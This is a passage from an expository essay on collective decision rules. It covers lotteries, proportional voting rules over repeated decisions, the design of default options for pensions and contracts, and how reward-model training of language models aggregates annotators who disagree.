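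The most serious objection concerns high stakes. Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial, and consider lotteries more suitable for a small group that repeatedly chooses a meeting place. Heitzig and colleagues likewise recommend their methods only for frequent decisions that are not momentous. A firehouse may stand for fifty years, so the losing side can't expect the next draw to make up for its loss. If the village is exactly tied and has no good compromise, tossing a coin may still be its best option. At 51–49, random dictatorship would require the larger side to give up a certain win for almost nothing in return.

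Heitzig and colleagues let online participants choose between MaxParC and plurality for dividing real money. A sizeable fraction chose MaxParC, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority methods.

The two main rules differ greatly in how much they rely on chance. Maximal lotteries would rarely need it in political elections, because most have a Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship randomises whenever two voters have different favourites, so even an eccentric proposal with one supporter can win. In a town of 1,000 people that draws a ballot every week, such a proposal would win about once in twenty years. Heitzig and Simmons suggest requiring a minimum level of support to keep dangerous options out of the draw, but this takes away some of the equal power the lottery was meant to provide.

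## Proportional rules and repeated decisions

Random dictatorship is proportional only in the chances it gives each side, because a single firehouse can't be divided between two halves of a village. Formal definitions of proportionality deal with indivisible decisions by rounding down. In *Temporal Elections* (2024), for example, a voter who has a preference on every decision is entitled to the number of decisions divided by the number of voters, rounded down, because the exact share may be impossible to provide. Under the same rounding, 50 people out of 100 are entitled to nothing when there is only one decision, because their exact share is half a decision.

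A proportional result requires more to share out than a single indivisible outcome. The group can elect several people instead of one, settle several issues together, take account of who won earlier decisions, or divide a sum of money. Money is the easiest to divide, since half a budget can go to roads and half to parks. If the money pays for whole projects, it can't always be split so evenly, but a side that gets less one year can get more the next. Lackner et al., in *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, study when budget votes held over several years can give different groups of voters equal welfare in the long run.

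### Several seats

Proportional approval voting (PAV), based on an 1895 proposal by the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele, fills several seats from approval ballots. It scores every possible set of winners. Each voter adds 1 to a set's score for the first winner in it they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the set with the highest total wins.

Suppose a committee has two seats, 50 voters approve A1 and A2, and the other 50 approve B1 and B2. Each voter adds 1 point to a pair's score for the first winner they approve and 1/2 point for the second. A mixed pair, with one candidate from each side, scores 100 because all 100 voters approve one winner. A1 and A2 together score only 75, because 50 voters add 1 1/2 points each and the rest add none. The four mixed pairs tie, but choosing among them only decides between candidates whom the same voters approve. The even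 division of seats is also stable, because one side wins both seats only if it has more than two thirds of the voters.

With one seat, each voter can add at most 1 to the score, so PAV reduces to approval voting and the 50–50 tie returns. With three seats, giving two to A's side and one to B's scores 75 + 50 = 125, and giving one to A's side and two to B's scores the same, so only the third seat is tied.

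The fractions matter because a group of n voters adds n/x to the score when it wins its xth seat. PAV divides the seats so that these gains are about equal across groups, which makes each group's share of seats proportional to its size. If voters split 90–10 and there are ten seats, the larger group gets nine and the smaller gets one. If each voter's second and third winners counted 1/4 and 1/9 instead, and so on, the groups would get eight and two.

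*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced a minimum standard for such rules. With n voters and k seats, justified representation requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a winner. In the two-seat example n/k is 50, so electing A1 and A2 would violate the standard. With one seat n/k is 100, so it protects voters only when all 100 approve the same candidate. If the voters in the two-seat example split 51–49, the 49 fall just short of the threshold and have no guarantee, although PAV still elects a mixed pair by 100 to 76.5.

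### Ten issues and a 51–49 division

Suppose 100 people vote on ten yes-or-no issues, and the same 51 disagree with the same 49 on every issue. Under majority rule, the 51 win all ten. Proportional approval voting (PAV) can be applied by treating each issue as a seat. It then selects a five–five split, which scores 228.3, compared with 227.0 for six–four and 149.4 for ten–nil in favour of the larger group.

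The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, reaches a similar result with an artificial budget. Each person starts with 1 unit and each decision costs 10, so the group has just enough for all ten decisions. An answer can win only if its supporters can cover the cost. They split it equally, except that anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left. The rule picks the answer whose supporters need to pay least per person, deducts their payments and moves to the next decision.

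The larger side wins the first issue because its members would each pay less, 10/51 (0.196) compared with 10/49 (0.204) for the smaller side. It wins the next four issues in the same way, which leaves its members with 1 unit in total. The smaller side still has 49 units, so it wins the next four issues and has 9 left. Neither side can afford the tenth issue, so the group needs an additional rule to decide it. If that rule favors the side with more money left, each side wins five issues.

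Under this method the smaller side does not win until the sixth issue. It wins sooner under sequential Phragmén, which is adapted from a rule that the mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed for Swedish parliamentary elections in 1894. Each decision adds a total load of 1 to the voters who approve it, raising the lowest loads first, and the rule picks the answer whose supporters would end up with the lowest load. The larger side wins the first issue with a load of 1/51 per voter. A second win would raise that to 2/51, so the smaller side wins the second issue with a load of 1/49 per voter. The sides then alternate and finish with five wins each.

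Sequential Phragmén is a form of perpetual voting, in which a rule uses past decisions to make the next one. Other work treats the issues as a single set of public decisions. In *Proportional Public Decisions*, Skowron and Górecki (2022) prove strong guarantees for PAV and equal shares in that setting.

### What the rules guarantee

Real groups seldom divide the same way on every decision, so the guarantees must cover people who agree only some of the time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, use two standards. Both multiply a group's share of the voters by the number of decisions on which its members all approve some common answer, and round down. The result is 4 for the 49 people above and 5 for the 51, which leaves one decision that neither group can claim.

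If a group can claim a certain number of rounds, proportional justified representation requires that at least that many decisions each have the approval of some member of the group, though it may be a different member each time. Extended justified representation requires that a single member approve at least that many. Suppose two of four voters approve option a in all eight rounds, and the first also approves b and the second c. Together they can claim four rounds. Choosing b twice, c twice and options neither voter approves in the other four rounds meets the first standard but not the second, because each voter approves only two decisions.

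| Rule | What it must know in advance | Proportional justified representation | Extended justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Equal shares | The number of decisions | Only for groups that agree every time | Only for groups that agree every time |
| PAV | Every ballot on every issue | Yes | Yes |

Finding the best PAV outcome can take an impractical amount of computation, but Chandak and colleagues show that a faster version has the same guarantees. It changes one decision at a time and stops when no such change raises the score enough.

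Equal shares can fail a group that agrees only in early rounds. Suppose 70 voters oppose 30 in the first seven of ten rounds. In the last three, the 70 still agree with one another, but each of the 30 wants something different. The 70 win the first seven rounds and spend all their money. The 30 still have 1 unit each, but they can't combine it because they want different things. Nobody can afford the last three rounds, and the usual additional rules give those to the 70 as well, so the 30 get neither of the two decisions they could claim.

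*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a stronger guarantee that no rule can meet. Twelve voters make decisions over six rounds. Two voters are a sixth of the group, so the guarantee would give any two who agree even once at least one decision that either of them approves. In the first round, three blocs of four each want a different option. In the other five, all twelve voters want different things. The first round can satisfy only one bloc. In each of the other two blocs, at most one voter can go without a win, so at least six voters still need one, but the five remaining rounds can satisfy only one voter each. A guarantee therefore has to depend on how often a group agrees.

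Phillips and colleagues nevertheless find two stronger standards that some outcome always meets. The first protects a group in each round where all its members agree, unless one of them already approves enough decisions overall. The second, full justified representation, covers groups whose members agree only partially, based on what they could all get if they controlled a proportional number of rounds. Phillips and colleagues left open whether a fast method could always find an outcome that meets the second standard. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) shows that one can, using a standard that implies both and that a computer can satisfy and check efficiently. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to rankings, for instance by treating everyone's top two options as approved, then their top three, and so on.

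A group may adopt one fixed scoring formula to rank every future batch of options. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) shows that such a formula can give each type of voter its share on average, but none can guarantee that share in every batch.

### What proportionality costs

Proportional rules usually lower the total number of approvals. With the fixed 51–49 division, majority rule produces 510 approvals over ten issues and an equal split produces 500, a loss of 2%. With a 90–10 division, majority rule produces 900 and a nine-to-one split produces 820.

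The loss can be much larger when many voters agree with nobody. Suppose 10 of 100 voters always share a favourite and the other 90 all want different things. Over 10,000 decisions, always choosing the shared favourite yields 100,000 approvals. Plain justified representation, the weakest standard, requires only one decision for each of the other 90 voters, which lowers the total by less than 1%. Proportional justified representation gives the ten voters 1,000 decisions and each of the others 100, and the total falls to 19,000. Teh (2026) proves in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* that the worst-case loss from the weakest standard disappears as the number of decisions grows, while the loss from the stronger ones can persist.

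Proportional rules also give people reasons to misreport their preferences. Peters (2021) proves in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that no approval rule for three or more seats can be proportional, strategyproof and weakly efficient at once. The result holds when there are more candidates than seats and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats. Lederer reports a similar conflict for anonymous rules that divide seats between parties.

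Nobody has proved such a theorem for sequences of decisions, but Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, know of no rule that fully achieves both aims. The usual manipulation is free-riding, which means not supporting an answer that will win anyway. In one of their examples, three voters use equal shares to make four decisions, which cost 3/4 each. All three want the same answer in the first three rounds and different answers in the fourth. If they vote honestly, each has 1/4 left after three rounds and nobody can afford the fourth. But if one of them pretends to want something else in rounds two and three, the other two spend the rest of their money on the shared answer. The free-rider still has 3/4, buys the fourth round, and so gets the answer they want in all four.

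Free-riding under equal shares achieves little when two camps disagree about everything, because a camp's wins take the same total from its budget whichever members pay. Borodin and Lueger also show that under equal shares and sequential Phragmén, voters who care only about the current round have no reason to lie.

Letting voters take turns choosing is fully strategyproof, and it comes close to proportional justified representation once everyone has had many turns. If 100 voters were split 51–49, each would have ten turns over 1,000 decisions, and the two sides would make 510 and 490 of the choices. Over ten decisions, only ten people would have a turn, and all of them might be on the same side. Taking turns also makes no use of agreement among voters, since the person choosing can ignore everyone else. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, it produced the lowest average satisfaction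 of all the rules they compared.

### How the issues are divided up

Counting wins treats all issues as equally important. PAV gives the same score to all 252 ways of giving each side five of the ten issues, even if one side wins the firehouse and the other wins only votes on paint colours. Under sequential Phragmén, the larger side wins the odd-numbered issues, so whoever sets the agenda can help that side by putting the firehouse first, third or fifth. The council could also split the paint question into nine votes, one for each room of the village hall, and give the smaller side five wins of almost no value. Storable votes would at least let people save their votes for the firehouse.

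The outcome of majority rule also depends on how a decision is divided into issues. Suppose the village should build a firehouse only if it needs one and can afford it. If 34 people believe both, 33 believe only that it needs one and 33 believe only that it can afford one, a majority of 67 accepts each premise, but only 34 people favour building. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares issue-by-issue voting, which would approve the firehouse here, with voting on the case as a whole, which would reject it.

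The decisions may also be incompatible. If the village votes separately on the site of the firehouse and on which access road to widen, giving each side one decision could put the firehouse at site A and the wider road at site B, which is worse for both sides than either complete plan. The group can forbid such combinations, but this weakens the guarantees. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, find that when issues are linked, an outcome that meets the justified-representation standards is certain to exist only for restricted kinds of agenda. For a wider class of links, adapted versions of known rules meet the standards approximately.

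### Persistent minorities

The 49 people who lose all ten votes are a persistent minority, even though majority rule counts their ballots equally every time. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) warns that people in this position may eventually stop taking part.

Someone can accept the usual argument for majority rule and still favor helping people who are always outvoted. In the coin-toss version of the Rae–Taylor argument, each of 101 voters has less than one chance in 2,000 of losing all ten votes. If 100 people are instead split into fixed camps of 51 and 49, the 49 are certain to lose all ten. Majority rule still gives the highest average number of wins, but all of those wins go to the same 51 people.

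A majoritarian can reply that every proportional win for the smaller side is a decision that most people oppose. The 51 may reasonably ask why they should accept a worse school because they got their way about a road. Choosing the most approved answer each time also maximises total approvals and, as Borodin and Lueger note, gives nobody a reason to lie. Proportionality would give a group of 10% one decision in ten, however harmful its demands. If alliances shift from issue to issue, people who lose one vote will win later ones without a special rule.

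We can check the last point by counting how often the same people lose. The argument about total approvals is weak in an evenly divided group, where it justifies giving one side everything for a 2% gain. The objection about harmful demands is harder to answer, except by excluding some questions, such as basic rights, from the trade.

Majority rule on each issue also doesn't guarantee that most people will like the combined result, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976. Suppose two of five voters say yes to all three issues, and each of the other three says yes to a different single issue. Every issue passes 3–2, yet three of the five voters lose on two of the three issues. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) examines how much representation of voters' opinions must be lost for a set of decisions to have majority support as a whole. Requiring such support doesn't help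 the persistent minority when the camps are fixed, because the 51 in the majority like all ten results.

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on general election ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado. In Shasta County, California, a district had on average 1,682 voters and 32 offices and ballot measures to decide. PAV spread satisfaction more evenly than the actual method of choosing the most popular answer each time, and average satisfaction was almost as high. To do so, however, PAV would sometimes make a less popular candidate sheriff because that candidate's supporters had lost other contests. Voters would probably find that harder to accept than letting a fifth of a university department's members choose one in five new colleagues.

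## Defaults that individuals can change

An employee who dislikes the default contribution rate in a workplace pension can change it. People can also change the default settings of a printer, the brightness of a new television and the user settings of a language model. The group doesn't have to agree on one setting in these cases, but somebody still has to choose the default. In an election for county sheriff, by contrast, voters who wanted someone else have to accept the winner, because the county has only one sheriff.

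A default can harm people in two ways. Those who opt out lose something by doing so, such as the time it takes to find and fill in a form. Those who stay avoid that loss but may end up with an option that suits them badly. Someone who would lose L units by keeping the default and c units by leaving it is better off leaving if L is more than c. The best default has the lowest total of these two kinds of loss.

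In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested a simpler rule, choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. This requires only counting opt-outs, not measuring anyone's costs or losses. But they argued for the rule informally, and it doesn't determine which of two defaults to choose when the same number of people, say 50, would opt out of each.

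### An even split between two options

In the office that splits 50–50 over its printer, both defaults require the same total effort if opting out is equally hard for everyone. Otherwise, the default should favour the half for whom opting out is harder. Suppose the people who prefer one-sided printing know the software and can change the setting with 1 unit of effort, while the others need 3 units. For each of the 100 employees, keeping the wrong setting would be as bad as spending 10 units of effort, so anyone given the wrong default would change it. A one-sided default would require 50 × 3 = 150 units in total, and a two-sided default would require 50 × 1 = 50. Even if 60 people preferred one-sided printing, a two-sided default would be better, requiring 60 units rather than 120. The office should observe how much effort the change takes rather than ask employees, since both sides would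 have a reason to exaggerate.

If a wrong default is equally burdensome for both sides, the office can toss a coin to choose one default for everyone, or it can draw a separate default for each employee. With separate draws, an average of 25 people from each side would start with the wrong setting, so the total burden is the same as with a single default, but the two sides share it equally. The office can also learn from separate draws how many people keep whatever setting they are given, which it could not learn from a single default.

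### Why the most common preference is often a good default

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell work out when minimising opt-outs is the right rule for setting a default in *Optimal Default Options* (2020). Their main example is the 401(k), an American workplace pension in which employees choose what share of their pay to save. People in the model differ in their ideal saving rate, how burdensome they find opting out, and how quickly their loss grows as the default moves away from their ideal.

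They also differ in how well they weigh the effort of leaving against its later benefits, which the model describes with a number, β. Someone with a β of 1 weighs the two correctly. If β is 0.5, the person counts only half of the later loss from a poor contribution rate, and so leaves only if that loss is more than twice the opt-out cost. One possible cause of a β below 1 is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs.

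When opt-out costs are small, the best default is approximately the one that the largest weighted number of people accept. Each person's weight is η(1 − 1/(3β)), where η is their opt-out cost divided by the group's average.

The 3 in the formula comes from the shape of the loss curve. Suppose the opt-out cost is 3 units and β is 1. People stay if they would lose at most 3 units under the default, so their losses range from 0, for those who wanted exactly that rate, to 3. Near a person's ideal rate, a smooth loss curve is roughly a parabola, whose average height over this range is one third of its height at the edges. Those who stay lose about 1 unit on average and avoid the opt-out cost of 3. The table shows how a stronger bias changes this.

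| β | Largest loss people put up with | Average loss from staying | Opt-out cost avoided | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The average net gain doesn't depend on where the default is, so with mild bias the best default is the one that the most people accept. If ideal rates are unrelated to the other differences between people, and the loss depends only on distance from the ideal, the best default is approximately the mode, the most common ideal rate. The median beats other options in majority votes when the options lie on a line, but it has no special advantage here because people far from the default can opt out.

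The weights matter when people who want different rates also have different opt-out costs. In one of Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's simulations, the group with the highest ideal rates wants to save ten times as much as the lowest group and has ten times the opt-out cost. Counting everyone equally sets the default too low and never achieves 95% of the possible gain over a default of zero. Weighting people by the formula achieves more than 99% of that gain whenever at least 51% of people opt out.

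Such a strong correlation may be unusual. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) found that the best default depends on why people stay with it, but that minimising opt-outs loses little even when it isn't the best policy.

### When people overestimate the cost of leaving

If β is below 1/3, people who keep the default lose more on average than they would have lost by switching. The weights become negative, and the best default is one that leads people to switch, such as the least common ideal rate or a rate at one end of the scale.

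A fine for keeping the default can remove the need for this. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that, if everyone has the same opt-out cost and bias, the right fine is (1 − β) times that cost. With a cost of 3 and a β of 0.25, the fine is 2.25, so opting out costs only 0.75 more than staying. Someone who counts a quarter of their later loss will then opt out when the full loss is above 3, as they should. The employer can share out the revenue equally, but people who are happy with the default still have to pay the fine or go to the trouble of opting out.

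For a short list of options, the weight is η and does not depend on β. When opt-out costs are small and the options are far apart, almost everyone who accepts the default wanted that option, so they lose nothing by staying. Minimising weighted opt-outs is then right even if the bias is severe. The same weight favoured two-sided printing when 40 people faced a cost of 3 and 60 faced a cost of 1.

Many pension plans fall in between, because employees can choose any rate but many want one that earns their employer's full matching contribution. Suppose 30% of employees choose 6% when the default is far from 6%, and 50% end up at 6% when it is the default. About 60% of those who accept the default probably wanted exactly 6%. Only the other 40% lose anything by staying, so the average loss is 40% of the usual figure, and driving people away from the default would make sense only if β were below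 about 0.13. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's formula for this case multiplies the loss by the 60% instead of the 40%. That appears to be a slip, since it would make the loss greatest when everyone who stayed had wanted the default.

### Half want 3% and half want 10%

The case for the mode assumes that opt-out costs are small. A simple example (not from Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's paper) shows what happens in an evenly divided group when those costs are larger.

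Suppose 50 employees want to save 3% of their pay, 50 want to save 10%, and the plan allows any rate between the two. Each person's loss is the squared difference between their actual and ideal rates, in percentage points. Everyone has the same opt-out cost, c, and nobody is biased.

With a default of 3%, the people who want 10% would each lose 7² = 49 units by staying. They leave if c is below 49, for a total loss of 50c. A default of 10% gives the same total. With a default of 6.5%, everyone is 3.5 points from their ideal and loses 12.25 units by staying, for a total of 1,225. Since 50c is less than 1,225 when c is below 24.5, the default should be 3% or 10% if c is below 24.5 and 6.5% if it is above. No other default does better, because the best default is a half's ideal rate if only that half stays, and the midpoint if both stay.

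| Opt-out cost | Default of 3% or 10% | Default of 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 leave, total loss 250 | 100 leave, total loss 500 |
| 15 | 50 leave, total loss 750 | Nobody leaves, total loss 1,225 |
| 30 | 50 leave, total loss 1,500 | Nobody leaves, total loss 1,225 |
| 60 | Nobody leaves, total loss 2,450 | Nobody leaves, total loss 1,225 |

Minimising opt-outs gives the wrong answer when the cost of opting out is 15, or anywhere between 12.25 and 24.5. Nobody leaves the 6.5% default, but only because it is not quite bad enough to justify that cost.

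Bernheim and Mueller Gastell found this problem in simulations where ideal rates cluster around two peaks. Minimising opt-outs achieves nearly all of the possible gain when most people opt out, but as little as 77% in some cases when only 40% do, because it puts the default in the gap between the peaks, while the best default is close to the higher peak.

The midpoint does well when c is high because squaring the distance makes one large loss worse than two medium ones. If the loss were the distance itself, the total would be 350 for every default that nobody left, and the midpoint would never beat a peak. The threshold also depends on how even the split is. If a share q of the group wants the more popular rate, the best compromise is the average ideal rate, which beats the popular rate only if c is above 49q. That threshold is 24.99 for a 51–49 split and 44.1 for a 90–10 split.

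Under these assumptions, the midpoint would always be a better default than either peak if nobody could leave it (1,225 versus 2,450). A default at either peak is reasonable only because half the group can easily switch away from it.

### Requiring people to choose

An employer can also have no default and require everyone to choose. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that did this by accident. The final version appeared in 2009, with Gabriel Carroll as first author.

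Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. There was no real penalty for ignoring it, but it came with legally required forms, and only 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system for administrative reasons, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called to join.

The study compares people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69% of the first group had joined, compared with 41% of the second. This gap of 28 percentage points narrowed to 17 after two years and 5 after three and a half. At nine months, the first group was saving an average of 4.8% of pay, counting those who saved nothing. The second group took about three years to reach that rate.

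This was not a randomised experiment, and other features of the plan changed at the same time. Choi and colleagues think most of those changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of requiring a choice was larger. A more serious concern is that the first group expected to wait until January if they didn't join immediately, which may have hurried them. But that would only explain a gap during the first year, and people hired earlier in the year, who faced the longest wait, were no more likely to join. The 2004 draft of their paper shows that most of the effect was among people who saved less, with almost no gap among the highest savers, who joined at once under either system.

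The results also show that a count can mislead when there is a default. After three months, most of the 1998 group were not in the plan, although most people in the similar 1997 group had chosen to join. An employer who wants to know whether its staff are evenly divided should therefore ask a sample to choose without a default, as Bernheim and Mueller Gastell recommend.

Higher enrolment doesn't prove that people were better off, since some may have needed the money sooner. Choi and colleagues model when it is best to require people to choose. The effort of leaving a default varies from day to day, so it can make sense to wait for a day when it takes less effort. People with present bias wait too long, and those who don't foresee their own delays wait even longer. In the model, requiring a choice is best when people are very prone to procrastinate and their preferences are very diverse. If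 everyone would be happy with the same cheap investment fund, a default saves them the trouble of choosing. But if a single parent needs cash now and an older colleague needs to save quickly, any single savings rate will suit at least one of them badly.

An evenly divided group meets the diversity condition only if its two camps are far apart, and its members may not procrastinate at all. In the pension example, requiring everyone to choose costs 100c. When c is below 49, this is twice the cost of a default at one of the peaks. Without bias, requiring a choice only adds the opt-out cost for people who would have been happy with the default.

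### Real costs and mistaken ones

When someone keeps a default, an observer can't easily tell whether opting out would have been a real burden. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2022) shows that the best policy can depend on this: minimising opt-outs is best if the apparent costs of opting out are mostly real, and making people choose is best if those costs mostly reflect mistakes.

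In the 2020 manuscript of their paper, Goldin and Reck start from the "as-if" cost, which is the cost that people's behaviour implies. If people leave the default only when they would gain more than $2,000, their as-if cost is $2,000. All of that cost is real if choosing a pension takes a lot of painful thought, part of it is real if people overestimate the effort, and none of it is real if they never thought about the pension. All three explanations can produce the same choices, so data on choices alone can't separate them.

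In the pension example, suppose the as-if cost is 50 units, so nobody leaves any default between 3% and 10%. The best default is 6.5%, with a total loss of 1,225. If the real cost of choosing is r, requiring everyone to choose costs 100r, which is better if r is below 12.25, or 24.5% of the as-if cost. But the employer can't tell whether r is that low, because all 100 people keep the default whether r is 0 or 50.

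Goldin and Reck estimate the threshold for one American company's 401(k) plan. Requiring a choice is best if less than 8% of the as-if cost (about $160 for the median employee) is real. Above that, the company should minimise opt-outs by setting the default at the rate that earns the full employer match. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's β measures the same share, and their threshold for a continuous scale is one third. The company's threshold is probably lower because many employees want exactly the matched rate and lose nothing when it is the default.

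Goldin and Reck (2017) point out in an earlier draft that an employer that doesn't know the real cost has some reason to prefer a default. The success of requiring a choice depends much more on that cost than the success of a default does. In the example, if r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, requiring a choice costs 2,500 units on average, while the midpoint costs 1,225 whatever r is. The case for requiring a choice is also weaker if people choose badly. If employees save too little for reasons unrelated to the default, a fairly high default may help them more than requiring a choice.

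Some people stay with a default because they treat it as advice. In two laboratory experiments and a survey, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found that people's willingness to accept a default depended on their own knowledge and on how well their interests matched those of whoever set it. People were more likely to follow a default than to follow equally informative advice. This is a particular problem in an evenly divided group. If the employer picked 10% by tossing a coin, it should tell employees so that they don't mistake the default for a recommendation.

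### Defaults in contract law

Courts face a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover a dispute. They fill the gap with a default rule, which the parties could have replaced by writing their own term. The usual approach is a majoritarian default, the term that most parties would have wanted, which saves most of them from having to write it down. But if parties are evenly split between two terms, neither has a majority. As with the printer, the better default may then be the one that favours the parties who would find it harder to write a different term.

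In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described another kind of default, the penalty default, which is a term that at least one party would not want. This gives that party a reason to negotiate a different term and reveal information in the process.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits because it could not have foreseen them. Suppose 50 senders would lose 10 units from a delay and 50 would lose 100. If carriers automatically owed the full amount, the senders who would lose 100 could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price, and carriers wouldn't know which parcels needed extra care. If carriers owe only ordinary losses, the senders who would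 lose 100 have a reason to tell the carrier, and the other 50 don't need to do anything.

Ayres and Gertner give a second example from American sales law. If a contract leaves out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court will generally not enforce it. The parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can work one out later. Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that penalty defaults don't exist in contract law and that the supposed examples have other explanations.

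An unattractive default works only if people know about it and can choose something else. A company that ships goods every week will learn the rule, but a new employee who never opens the pension leaflet may be stuck for years with a contribution rate that the employer chose because nobody would want it.

### Personalised defaults

An employer that can predict what employees want doesn't need to give them all the same default. Suppose a method based on age and salary correctly predicts whether an employee wants 3% or 10% in 80% of cases, and the burden of opting out, c, is small enough that everyone with the wrong rate switches. Then only 20 of the 100 employees switch, so the total loss is 20c, compared with 50c under a single default.

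Personalised defaults are most useful when a group is evenly divided. If 90 people wanted 3% and 10 wanted 10%, a single default of 3% would be wrong for only 10 people, a total burden of 10c. A personalised method that was wrong about 20 people would raise the total to 20c. At 50–50, any method that is right more than half the time reduces the total, though the reduction may not justify the cost of collecting the data.

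Sunstein supported personalised defaults in *Deciding by Default* (2013), partly because they can combine the convenience of a default with some of the accuracy of individual choice. But unlike a single default, they require the employer to collect information about people, and their errors fall mostly on those who are unusual for their age or income. An employer that predicts preferences from past behaviour can also mistake the effect of an old default for a preference. Choi and colleagues add that American regulators at the time would have treated a tailored pension default as financial advice, which employers were not allowed to give.

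### When one person's choice affects others

Two-sided printing saves paper, which may benefit people other than the person printing. This favours a two-sided default only if some people who dislike the default don't change it. Suppose that 50 people dislike whichever default is chosen, and 30 of them change it. Then 70 people print on both sides under a two-sided default, compared with 30 under a one-sided default. If each person who prints on both sides benefits others by 1 unit, the two-sided default is better by 40 units.

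Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that when options lie on a continuous scale and people's bias is mild, a benefit to others should move the default above the mode of people's ideal rates. If ideal rates follow a bell curve, more people have ideal rates slightly below a default just above the mode than slightly above it, so the default raises more people's rates than it lowers. If ideal rates are normally distributed and losses are the same in both directions, the best default is between the 50th and 84th percentiles and rises with the benefit to others.

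In the pension example, the lower peak can be the better default if saving benefits other people. Suppose the opt-out cost is 5 units and every percentage point that someone saves is worth 1 unit to others. With a default of 10%, the highest rate allowed, the people who want 3% opt out and save 3%. With a default of 3.5%, they stay, and each loses 0.25 units but provides an extra 0.5 units to others. The people who want 10% opt out of the lower default and save 10% in both cases, so the lower default produces more saving.

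Sometimes a person's decision to leave directly harms those who stay. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell mention health insurance, where better individual choices can make the market work worse. If healthy employees leave a generous plan for a cheaper one, the people who remain cost more to insure and their premiums may rise. Making it easier to leave would then help each person who left but could make the group as a whole worse off.

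## Default answers of language models trained on divided judgements

If a user asks a language model whether a universal basic income would help the economy and doesn't say what kind of answer they want, the model gives a default answer. The model's developer shapes that default partly by training the model on the judgements of annotators, people whom the developer asks to compare answers. If the annotators disagree, the training has to turn their judgements into a single pattern of behaviour. It then acts as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one, with the annotators as voters and the possible answers as options.

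### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers usually train language models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read a question and two answers, and pick the answer they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

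Developers commonly fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the scores that make the annotators' actual decisions most probable. In this model, equal scores predict an even split between two answers, and a gap of 1 predicts a 73–27 split in favour of the higher-scoring answer.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers to one question exactly as the Borda voting rule would. This holds if the developer knows the true share of annotators who prefer each answer in every pair, and if each answer can have any score. An answer's Borda score here is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another answer drawn at random from the comparison set.

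At the best fit, each answer's predicted average share equals its actual average share, because otherwise a small change in the answer's score would improve the predictions. The predicted average is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

Like Borda's rule, the fit can therefore overrule a majority. In the earlier example, where 51 people rank three options ABC and 49 rank them BCA, B scores about 0.71 higher than A, although a majority prefers A to B. Many developers avoid this, perhaps unintentionally, by first reducing the judgements on each pair to the majority's choice and discarding the rest as noise. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which puts A first.

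### An even split and a one-point lead

When annotators split 50–50 between two answers, the best fit to their judgements gives both the same score, so training on those judgements doesn't change the odds between them. If the model produced answer A 80% of the time beforehand, it still does. That leaning comes from the text and examples used in earlier training, not from the annotators' votes. In effect, it breaks the tie much as an unwritten fixed order of the answers would.

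If a share p of annotators prefers A, the fitted gap between the scores is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). At 51–49 it is 0.04. The last stage of training multiplies the odds of each answer by an exponential factor, so that

final odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(β × gap),

where β is the tilt strength. A weaker penalty for leaving the earlier behaviour means a larger β. With a tilt strength of 50, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, which turns equal starting odds into about 88 to 12.

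The table gives the chance of answer A after training, starting from equal odds.

| Annotators' split | Tilt of 1 | Tilt of 10 | Tilt of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A tilt of 1 reproduces the annotators' split, as random dictatorship would, and a very large tilt approximates majority rule. But the result also depends on the starting odds. If the model produced A only 10% of the time beforehand, a 51–49 majority for A and a tilt of 50 would raise this to 45%, so the minority's answer would still be more common.

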